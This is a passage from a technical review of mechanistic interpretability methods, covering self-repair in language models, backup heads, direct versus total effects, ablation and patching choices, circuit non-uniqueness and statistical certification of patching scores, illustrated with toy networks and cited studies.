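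Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on general text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect when the head is removed. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the direct effect that was lost, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

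Part of this repair involves no response from any component. Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual stream, and the last normalisation then divides by a smaller scale factor, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. For a head with no components after it, with s the scale factor before the removal and s′ the one after it,

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · change in direct effect

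Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head reduces the scale factor so that s/s′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the direct effect. In one head of Pythia-160M, s/s′ was measured on the tokens where the head contributed most. It was above 1 for about 91% of them when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, and for all of them when the output was set to zero.

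How much of self-repair this explains is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda put it at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the repair in one place and as a share of the head's direct effect in another. If the network repaired half the loss, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the repair. They advise treating the number as a rough indication. Much of the rest came from a few neurons in late MLPs, many of which performed erasure. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron often restored at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect. Which neurons did this depended on the prompt.

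Later work confirms that the effect is common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured it in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, using single neurons and single channels of attention heads as components. When he removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their direct contributions. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the name task steadily strengthened the model's self-repair for name mover 9.9, until the repair changed abruptly. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, although Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from this technique, which switches off parts of the network at random during training.

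### Repair or standing opposition?

Removing a component compares only two states, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on after damage or always responds to the earlier one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the damage gradually. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured at each step how much later units contributed to the verdict.

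Of 81 later units, 68 had contributions that changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal. Fifty-two of these moved against it, supporting the right verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that already exists in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same pattern.

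The straight line is evidence against a component that activates only when the signal falls below some threshold, but by itself it doesn't show that the component opposed the signal before the signal was reduced. With x = 1, component b in the small network equals 0.7 − 0.7 · a, which is also a straight line, yet b contributes nothing in the clean run. Some of the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested clearly did oppose the right verdict in the intact model, including one in Qwen2.5-7B whose contribution went from −5.7 to +8.7. Others were inactive there, which fits backup better. The sample is also selective, because the team chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

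Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two results are compatible. Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of true and false answers, and a change of scale alters that difference less than it alters a single large logit. They also replaced an activation with one from a similar statement, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

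Path patching from one head to another can completely miss how backup heads respond when other heads are disabled. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two interventions on retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Disabling the retrieval heads completely raised the direct contribution of the backup heads. Removing only what the retrieval heads send directly to the backup heads left that contribution about the same or slightly lower. The backup response therefore seems to depend on influence that reaches the backup heads by other routes, for example through components in between.

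### Removing several components at once

The small network shows why tests of single components fail here:

| Removed | y | Change from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | −1 |

Removing b alone has no effect, but removing it once a is gone has an effect of −0.7. Removing a has an effect of −0.3 while b is in place and −1 when b is gone. The effects of the two single removals add up to −0.3, less than a third of the effect of removing both, which is −1.

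*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this into a search method. It disables a known circuit and then looks for components that were weak before and have become important. In the small network, it would disable a and find b. The method recovered known backup heads and also worked on other architectures.

It needs a circuit to start from, because testing all combinations instead is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The joint effect can also exceed the sum of the single effects well before anything fails completely. In the models where two neurons carried the verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakening both a little changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone.

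### Redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that these are old problems for counterfactual theories of causation, on which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock that could break a bottle on its own. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle would still have broken if only one had been thrown, so neither seems to be a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, they call it preemption. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption because the earlier heads keep the later ones from acting.

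Removing a preempting component can reveal the effect of the component it preempts, but when an output is overdetermined, removing one component may reveal no effect. For example, if two independent components feed an OR gate and both output 1, removing either one doesn't change the gate's output, so its direct and total effects are both zero. Mueller recommends also activating components in runs where they are normally inactive, which would reveal the effect of each input on the gate.

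Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The causes of an effect in a network usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference. Evidence from Oskin makes redundancy more plausible. For many predictions, he searched for a small set of components that still produces the right token when he sets everything else at that position to zero. Searches from two different starting points often found different sets, and in about a fifth of cases the two sets shared no components. But a set that can produce the token alone may depend on other components, or be suppressed by them, when all are active. To show overdetermination, one would also have to remove each set from the intact model and find that the prediction survives.

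Mueller also argues that causation does not always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducks. The boulder did not cause him to survive. Similarly, in the small network with full backup, b depends on a and the output depends on b, but removing a leaves the output unchanged.

Dependence can also fail to carry along a chain that has no second route. Suppose component A changes B from 1 to 2, and C responds only to whether B is above 0. Then B depends on A and C depends on B, but this change in A makes no difference to C. Mueller cites sufficient conditions from Joseph Halpern for ruling out both failures, which are that A can give B each of its possible values and that every path from A to C passes through B. Single neurons and heads rarely meet the second condition, because the residual stream provides so many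 paths around them. The whole residual stream can meet it but is hard to interpret.

For this reason, a search that keeps only components with an effect on the output can leave intermediate components unexplained. An earlier study had traced how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item of a series, but nothing that led into this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target and found features for single numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after. These influence the layer 3 feature even if their separate effects on the output were too small to pass the earlier test. The new search also produced a larger graph, and some of what it found had more to do with the test texts, such as a feature for numbered citations.

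### Early and late components

Even without self-repair, measures of direct influence favour late layers, because early layers mostly produce information that later layers process. At positions before the last token, early layers have no direct route to the output.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, gives a striking example from a reward model, a network that scores texts and whose scores developers use to train language models. Its output is one number, a weighted sum of the final residual stream, so the direct contributions are easy to compute. Nadaf compared them with the effects of activation patching for one pair of texts, of which people had judged one more helpful:

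| Rank | By direct contribution | By patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP of layer 31, the last: 5.60 | MLP of layer 0, the first: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP of layer 30: 1.90 | MLP of layer 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP of layer 29: 0.91 | attention of layer 0: 6.09 |

The late MLPs had patching effects near zero. Over all 64 components, the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.445). Nadaf repeated the comparison for two other kinds of judgement and for a second reward model. Four of the six correlations were negative and the highest was only 0.125, but each was calculated from a single pair of texts.

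Nadaf's explanation is that parallel routes compensate for a lost late MLP, while nothing can replace the early layers. This cannot be right for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation follows it. Apart from the normalisation, its direct and total effects must be equal if both measurements use the same replacement. The gap between 5.60 and almost zero therefore probably comes from how the effects were measured. An MLP may contribute similarly large amounts to the scores of both texts, so swapping its outputs between them changes little.

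The large number for the first MLP also needs care, because Nadaf's patches replace a component's output at every position of the text, while the direct contributions come only from the last position. Exchanging the first MLP's output everywhere comes close to exchanging the texts. It may also put the network into a state that neither text produces, since the scores of the two texts in such pairs differ by only 6.4 on average. The example shows that the two methods can rank components in opposite ways, but not how much of the disagreement comes from indirect influence.

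McGrath and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they measured both effects at the last token position and over all their factual prompts. Removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. The effect of removing one of the last layers was almost entirely direct, because few layers come after it.

### Opposition and interaction

Direct contributions can be negative, and in large models the negative ones are substantial. Across the eighteen models Oskin examined, the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. In the model he studied most closely, they totalled about twenty times the net, so the contributions in favour totalled about twenty-one times the net.

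This makes percentages of credit hard to interpret. Oskin reports that 53 components carry 90% of a typical prediction, meaning their contributions add up to 90% of the net. If contributions are counted regardless of sign, it takes 23,971 components to reach 90% of the total. He prefers the smaller number, and removing the highest-ranked components does change predictions, while removing random ones rarely does. But with so much cancellation, many other groups of components would also add up to 90% of the net, so the fact that these 53 are the largest contributors doesn't make the others irrelevant.

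Whether a component helps or hurts can also depend on the rest of the network. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this by multiplying the output of every attention head by a gate, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They trained only the gates to make the model do a task as well as possible, once with a slight pressure to open them and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays open under both pressures, and interferes with it if the gate stays closed under both. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant to the task.

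Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds on four Llama 3 models, and the results for individual heads varied widely. In one 3-billion-parameter model, 72.8% of heads facilitated a set of grammar tasks in at least one fit, but only 0.7% did so in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 74.4% and 18.3%. They conclude that the models contain several groups of heads that can do a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

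The small network with full backup shows how this can happen. Either component alone produces the full output, so under pressure to close gates, one fit may keep a and close b, and another may do the opposite. Each fit correctly describes a different reduced network. Some of the variation in the Llama models may instead come from how the gates were trained. But when Nam and colleagues switched heads off according to each head's label, performance changed in the predicted direction, so the labels seem right relative to the other gates of the same fit.

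Interaction is not always this strong. In the gender-bias study *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Jesse Vig and colleagues divided the effect of changing the prompt into a part that passed through the components under study and a part that bypassed them. Unlike in the small network, the two parts nearly added up to the total, so the two routes interacted little for that behaviour. Effects that add up can still be very different, as the direct and indirect effects of *a* are.

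### Which effect deserves the credit?

To find which components directly produced an answer, researchers should use the direct effect, which measures what a component added to the output in the run that took place. The total effect is the right measure for predicting what would happen if a component were removed, because the rest of the network would respond to the removal. Researchers go wrong when they treat either number as the component's importance in general.

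Two versions of the small network, one with no backup and one with full backup, have the same component values on the clean input, and a supplies the whole output in both. The total effect of a is −1 without backup and 0 with full backup. The total effect therefore partly measures how replaceable a is, which depends on components that did nothing in the clean run. A component with strong backup would have a small total effect however much it contributed. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may have stronger backup.

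The direct effect has the opposite weakness. It credits only the last component to write to the output, so the heads that detect the repeated name in the GPT-2 circuit get no credit. It can also give a component too much credit. In the erasure network, a adds 1 to the output and a later component always removes 0.7 of it, so the direct effect overstates a's overall effect.

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect was irrelevant, or important and compensated for, if the network fully repairs its loss. McGrath and colleagues suggest answering this with Halpern's theory of actual causality, which defines what caused a particular event. In one version, we may hold other variables at the values they actually had while we change the suspected cause. If we hold the backup b at its actual value of 0, removing a changes the output, so a caused it, however good the backup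 is. When two rocks hit the bottle at once, neither passes this test alone, but the two together do. The theory gives sensible results in both kinds of case, but it doesn't determine how much credit each component should get.

One could combine the measures by averaging each component's effect over the possible orders of removal, as the Shapley value does in game theory. Removing a lowers the output by 0.3 if it goes first and by 1 if it goes second. For b, the drops are 0 and 0.7. The averages are 0.65 for a and 0.35 for b, which add up to the full output of 1. This method detects b, but it assigns b about a third of the output even though b contributed nothing in the clean run. It also gives a less than it supplied, because the average measures what the components can do across several damaged versions of the network.

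Rushing and Nanda point out that someone who only wants to list the important components of a circuit doesn't need exact effects. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if the network repairs half the loss, and only borderline components are misclassified. Someone who wants to delete components to make a model smaller has less room for error. With full backup, a and b each have a total effect of zero, so each looks safe to delete, but deleting both reduces the output to zero.

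## How the comparison chosen changes the credit

An effect is a difference between two cases. If an experimenter reports that component a has an effect of −0.3, the full claim is that y falls by 0.3 when a outputs 0 rather than 1, on the input x = 1, with b free to change in response. Holding b fixed changes the effect to −1. Replacing a's output with a value other than 0 also changes the effect, and can change which component looks more important.

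Suppose the reference input is x = 0.5 instead of x = 0. In that run, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.175. The table gives the total effect of putting each component's reference value into the clean run:

| Reference input | Effect of a | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| x = 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.175 |

With x = 0.5 as the reference, b has the larger effect, although it contributes nothing to the clean output.

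The reverse can also happen. If we add a third component c that outputs 2 on every input, then y = a + b + c. In the clean run, c supplies two thirds of the output, but patching it from one run into another changes nothing because its value is always 2.

### What the reference prompt leaves unchanged

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the choice of reference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the reference prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching locates the components that process the landmark. If it is an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, patching locates the components that represent the language, but may miss those that retrieve the Colosseum's location. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that detects that the answer should be a country, because both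 prompts call for one.

The name task from the GPT-2 study shows how one component can get two very different scores on the same clean prompt:

| Prompt | Right answer | Where the right answer first stands |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | first |
| Reference A: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | second |
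| Reference B: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | first |

A head might signal only whether the right answer is the first or the second name. With reference A, the head's output changes, and patching it directs the model to the wrong name. With reference B, its output stays the same, so the measured effect of patching is zero, although the model relies on the head just as much. Wang and colleagues found a position signal of this kind in the S-inhibition heads. An experimenter who used only reference B would have missed it.

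Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt when searching for components, because these help show which property each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. A circuit can pass a test on a narrow range of prompts because the components it leaves out never had to change.

### Zeros, averages and better constants

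Ablation needs no reference prompt, but it still needs a replacement value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways that value can damage performance. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. What they call spoofing gives later components misleading information, so that they may respond as if the input were different or receive a contradictory combination of values, like the hybrid states under path patching. Only deletion should count if the aim is to measure the information a component supplied.

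| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the whole output, including any constant part | later components may never have received a zero |
| Mean | average over a dataset | whatever varies with the input | the average may match no real input |
| Resampled | output on another input, drawn at random | whatever varies with the input | later components get a definite but wrong signal |
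| Matched prompt | output on a similar prompt that lacks the relevant property | only what differs between the prompts | the value can still carry information about the clean prompt |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage on average | whatever varies with the input | later components can compensate as well as possible |

Zero ablation, which sets the constant component c to 0, lowers y by 2, while the other methods leave y unchanged. It correctly measures what c adds to the output but is misleading about how much information c carries about x.

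Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with a constant. They start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent until the ablated network's predictions are as close as possible to the original ones. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, none of which does better than the best one.

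To compare the methods on component a, let x be 0 or 1 equally often and let b respond. The last column averages the squared change in y over both inputs:

| Ablation of a | Replacement | Change in y at x = 1 | Change in y at x = 0 | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.5 | 0.136 |
| Resampled | 0 or 1 | −0.3 or 0 | 0 or +1 | 0.273 |
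| Optimal | about 0.08 | −0.28 | +0.08 | 0.041 |

Resampling does more than six times as much damage as the optimal constant, though neither gives the network any information about x. Most of the excess comes from runs with x = 0 in which resampling sets a's output to 1, so the network answers as if x were 1. Zero ablation does well here only because 0 is a's actual output on one of the inputs.

The differences are of a similar size in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson removed attention heads and MLPs one at a time on the name task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They attribute the rest of the damage under those three methods to spoofing. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson used the ranking from matched prompts as a yardstick. Its rank correlation was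 0.907 with optimal ablation, about 0.83 with mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 with zero ablation.

Matched prompts are harder to construct for behaviours that are less clear-cut than the name task, which is an argument for optimal ablation. But optimal ablation measures how replaceable a component is, because Li and Janson define importance by how well the network could do without it. In the small network with full backup, the best constant for a is 0. Replacing a with 0 does no damage on either input, so a gets no credit.

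### The scale of the measure

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits more than other behaviour measures, because each component adds to it roughly linearly. If the measure is a probability, the credit for the same contribution depends on how far ahead the right answer already was. Suppose a component adds 2 to the right answer's logit lead over its only rival. If the two were tied, the probability of the right answer rises from 50% to 88%. If the lead was already 4, it rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when the lead changes sign, so the credit goes to whichever component caused that change.

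The logit difference can be misleading when clean values are patched into the reference run. That run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

A circuit that leaves out heads that write against the right answer can score above 100%, so the score is a poor guide to whether the circuit is complete. A distance between the full output distributions penalises deviations in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem of how to handle these heads unsolved.

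### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

The small network outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the reference run, where x = 0. Noising a, by putting its reference value of 0 into the clean run, lowers y by 0.3, which is 30% of the difference between the runs. Denoising a, by putting its clean value of 1 into the reference run, raises y by 1, the whole difference, because b stays at 0 when x is 0. An experimenter who ran only one of these tests would therefore consider a to be a minor contributor if they chose noising, or the whole explanation if they chose denoising.

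Heimersheim and Nanda explain such differences with logic gates. Unlike the gates used earlier, these have two independent inputs, A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the reference run:

| Gate | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | −1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 0 | +1 |

Noising removes A's clean value while B keeps its clean value, so a large effect shows that A is necessary given the rest of the clean run. Denoising supplies A's clean value while B stays at its reference value, so a large effect shows that A is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Each input to the AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, while each input to the OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to the OR gate.

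These verdicts depend on the two prompts being compared. If the experimenter swaps the clean and reference prompts, noising becomes denoising. The behaviour to explain is then an output of 0, which either input to an AND gate can produce on its own.

We also learn little about earlier components from finding that a later one is sufficient. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect, but restoring the head alone does not, because the word at the second position is still wrong. Noising shows that the model needs both the head and the neuron.

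Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested both noising and denoising on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model chose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. They patched whole attention and MLP layers on 71 pairs of prompts. Layer 24, the attention layer with the largest effect, had a disruption score of about 0.56 under noising but a recovery score of about 0.17 under denoising. Attention layer 21, another of the top four components, also had a higher disruption score than recovery score.

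Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these layers are more necessary than sufficient, and the scores support this. They also take the asymmetry as a sign of redundancy, but the gates suggest the opposite. If several layers could each produce the behaviour, noising one would disrupt it little and denoising one would restore much of it. A layer that breaks the behaviour when noised but cannot restore it alone when denoised is more like an input to an AND gate. The asymmetry is also somewhat uncertain. Elsewhere the paper describes attention around layer 24 as roughly balanced, and gradient estimates on the same kind of prompts show attention in layers 19 to 24 contributing more to recovery than to disruption.

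### From a circuit to "the" circuit

If patching a set of components changes a behaviour, this shows only that changing those components shifts the output on average. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object to the common practice of calling such a set *the* mechanism, which implies that the behaviour needs the set and that no other set would do. They compared wording with evidence for 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They call these mismatches only potential, because they inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely.

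They call an intervention sufficient if it is enough to shift the output. By that standard, setting a to 0 in the clean run is sufficient, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda would count the resulting drop as evidence that a is necessary.

Joshi and colleagues also hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim about what the output would have been on a particular prompt without the set, and that interventions alone cannot establish it. They ask for a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. For a network, the researcher already has that model and can rerun the same prompt with the set disabled. The rerun shows whether the set was necessary for that prompt and that replacement value, but not what happens on untested prompts or whether the set is unique.

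They endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test in both directions, which works well in the small network, where a has a backup. Denoising a restores the full output, which suggests that a is the whole mechanism. But noising a removes only 0.3, which shows that something else can take over. Denoising a and b together restores the full output and noising them together removes all of it, so the larger set passes both tests.

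However, following the advice doesn't establish that only one set of components passes the tests. In the version of the network with a stream r, a writes to r, and b and the output read from it. Components a and r then have the same effects in both directions, −0.3 and +1, because they are successive points on one route. Without the backup, a alone and r alone would each pass both tests completely. The tests also don't exclude superfluous parts, since the set of all components passes them too.

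Trained networks show the same lack of uniqueness on a larger scale. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five openly available Pythia language models, 75 circuits in total.

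In the four larger models, each circuit on its own kept at least about 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit's connections reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to under half a percent in the rest. The circuits were therefore close to sufficient and also necessary, but they differed greatly from one another. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits extracted from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Each circuit still worked about as well on other word samples as on the one used to extract it.

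The difference between 38.5% and 36.6% is statistically reliable. To test whether it means that the model processes rare and common words differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that appeared for only one band to the connections shared by all conditions. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Their small advantage on their own band was no longer significant under mean ablation. Zero ablation showed no clear advantage either, but it reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, leaving little to compare. To check the method, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules that depend on different components, and the same procedure detected the difference.

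In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly the full performance of the circuits. They included most of the heads in the standard explanation of induction. The variation thus seems to lie mainly in which extra routes ACDC keeps, so it does not show that the model copies in 75 different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for differences at particular token positions or inside components.

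The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this variation. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains at least one of them. This raised the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected connections. Such a score supports a claim about the circuit's components, but not about the connections between them.

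The search method matters too. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, compares methods for locating circuits. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG had the best average score, and other gradient-based methods were competitive. EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection from gradients at several points between the clean and reference runs. It did much worse on the copying task. In the four larger models, its circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size, and it needed two to five times as many connections as ACDC to keep half. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG scores connections independently, so the highest-scoring ones may not form a working route. This one task doesn't overturn the benchmark average, but a method that scores well on average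 can still do badly on a particular task and circuit size.

### Averages and sampling error

Averaging over prompts can also blur the difference between necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a network combines components A and B as an AND gate on half the prompts and as an OR gate on the other half. On average, noising A lowers the output by 0.5 and denoising it raises the output by 0.5. A then looks half necessary and half sufficient, although on each prompt it is entirely one and not the other. The problem also arises outside toy cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the name task and found that the circuits fall into families that depend on the prompt's wording.

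An average over a sample of prompts also has sampling error, even though the network itself is deterministic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats every patching score as an estimate of a population average. The researcher has to state which inputs and which interventions the average covers, and the score has to lie between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within

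√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is about 0.03.

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence seems good enough, which invalidates this guarantee. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. The simplest kind has a margin of about 0.07 after 2,000 tests. A more elaborate kind is narrower when scores vary little, and in the experiments on GPT-2 small it reduced the margin to about 0.005. Searching through many components requires a further correction, because if a researcher computes a separate 95% interval for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, up to about seven of the intervals can be expected to miss the true value.

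Asiaee applied the method to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the name task, restoring the heads' clean values in the reference run. The estimated recovery was between 95.9% and 97.2%, and the three name movers alone reached 96.4%. With the narrower intervals, 840 tests were enough to certify that these three heads recover at least 95%. Because this was a denoising experiment, the clean values of the name movers already contained the results of the earlier heads in the circuit, just as the neuron's value did in the Nobel example. The high recovery therefore doesn't show that the rest of the circuit hardly matters. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with averages and needed many more heads. Asiaee also limits each score to the range from 0 to 1, so a patch that makes the answer worse counts as 0 and one that overshoots counts as 1.

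The choice of interventions can affect the result far more than sampling error. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and measured how often the reduced and original networks gave the same prediction after matching interventions. Each intervention replaced some of the units' values with values from another image. When each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced, the best reduction agreed with the original in 99.0% of cases. At 50%, agreement for the same pair of networks fell to 68.9%, with a margin of error under five percentage points. A claim that the reduced network preserves the original's behaviour therefore has to specify how strongly the experimenter disturbed the networks.

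## From making a difference to performing a role

A patching effect shows that a behaviour depends on a component, but not what the component does. A component is causally relevant if it makes a difference to the behaviour by some specified criterion. Its causal role is the operation it performs, such as detecting a repeated name or copying a name to the output. Components with different roles can have the same patching effect.

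Suppose a prompt asks for one of two names, Mary or John, and two heads, h and k, feed a later head. The later head adds this amount to the logit of Mary minus the logit of John:

y = h · k

Attention produces products of this kind because a head multiplies the information it fetches from a position by the weight it gives that position. In one network, h carries the answer. It outputs 1 for Mary and −1 for John, while k outputs 1 on any prompt that has a right answer. In another network the two heads swap jobs, so k carries the answer and h only scales it. Both heads output 0 on a reference prompt without a right answer. On a clean prompt whose answer is Mary, the networks behave as follows:

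| Change to h | y if h carries the answer | y if h only scales it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| value from the reference prompt | 0 | 0 |
| doubled | 2 | 2 |
| value from a prompt whose answer is John | −1 | 1 |

Patching h from the reference prompt has an effect of −1 in both networks, and doubling h gives the same result in both. Only patching in the value from the John prompt distinguishes the two roles.

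Path patching could show whether h acts on the later head's attention weight or on the information that head retrieves. This would narrow down h's role but not settle it, because a head that works through attention can select the answer as well as scale it. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act on the attention of the name movers, and reversing the position signal they carry made the model favour the wrong name.

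### Predictions that separate rival roles

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include the step from relevance to role among their five principles for inferring mechanisms. They ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and use it to predict where and when an intervention will have its effect, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay roughly the same.

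In the example above, suppose h retrieves nothing itself but feeds the later head. If h carries the answer, inserting its value from a John prompt should change what the later head writes from Mary to John and leave that head's attention weight unchanged. If h only scales, inserting its value from the reference prompt should lower the attention weight without changing the information at the attended position. Both predictions concern quantities between h and the output, which a patching score does not measure.

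Hu and colleagues support the principle with a comparison from neuroscience. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a brain area called Nif severely disrupts the courtship song, but after permanent destruction of Nif the song recovers by itself. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, traced the difference to HVC, a song area that receives signals from Nif. Suddenly losing these signals disrupts HVC, which has its own function, but HVC returns to normal within days. They found a similar contrast in rats between temporary and permanent loss of the motor cortex.

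Hu and colleagues compare this to self-repair in language models, since in both cases the measured effect includes the response of the rest of the system. But sudden silencing makes Nif look more important for song than it is, whereas self-repair makes a component look less important than it was. Self-repair also happens within a single run, while the bird's brain takes days to adjust. The closest equivalent to the bird's recovery would be to remove a component and then train the network further. A quick recovery might mean that later components only had to adapt to unfamiliar inputs, or that other components had learned the missing operation, so recovery alone would not identify the removed component's role either.

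We can know what each component does without knowing how the components depend on each other. As an example, Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that plan a movement during a delay. Activity in both halves of a motor area predicts the movement. Each half might maintain the plan alone, the two might hold it redundantly, or each might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. The halves therefore seem to be partly redundant, with the intact one able to restore the other.

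In language models, the attention heads that most affect performance on a task can differ from those that represent a particular concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by their average patching effect and, separately, by how consistently their outputs represent a concept across question formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice. The two kinds of head lay in similar layers, but the top 20 of each ranking had almost no heads in common. Patching activations from one format into another still identified the heads with large effects rather than those that represent the concept consistently. A high patching score is therefore poor evidence that a head contains a format-independent concept. The heads that represent the concept consistently may still contribute to the task, because patching single heads can miss a contribution when other heads compensate for it.

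### A test against a matched control

The John prompt in the example tests specificity, meaning whether the output depends on which value a component supplies. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) makes specificity a formal requirement and applies it to how language models explain their own answers.

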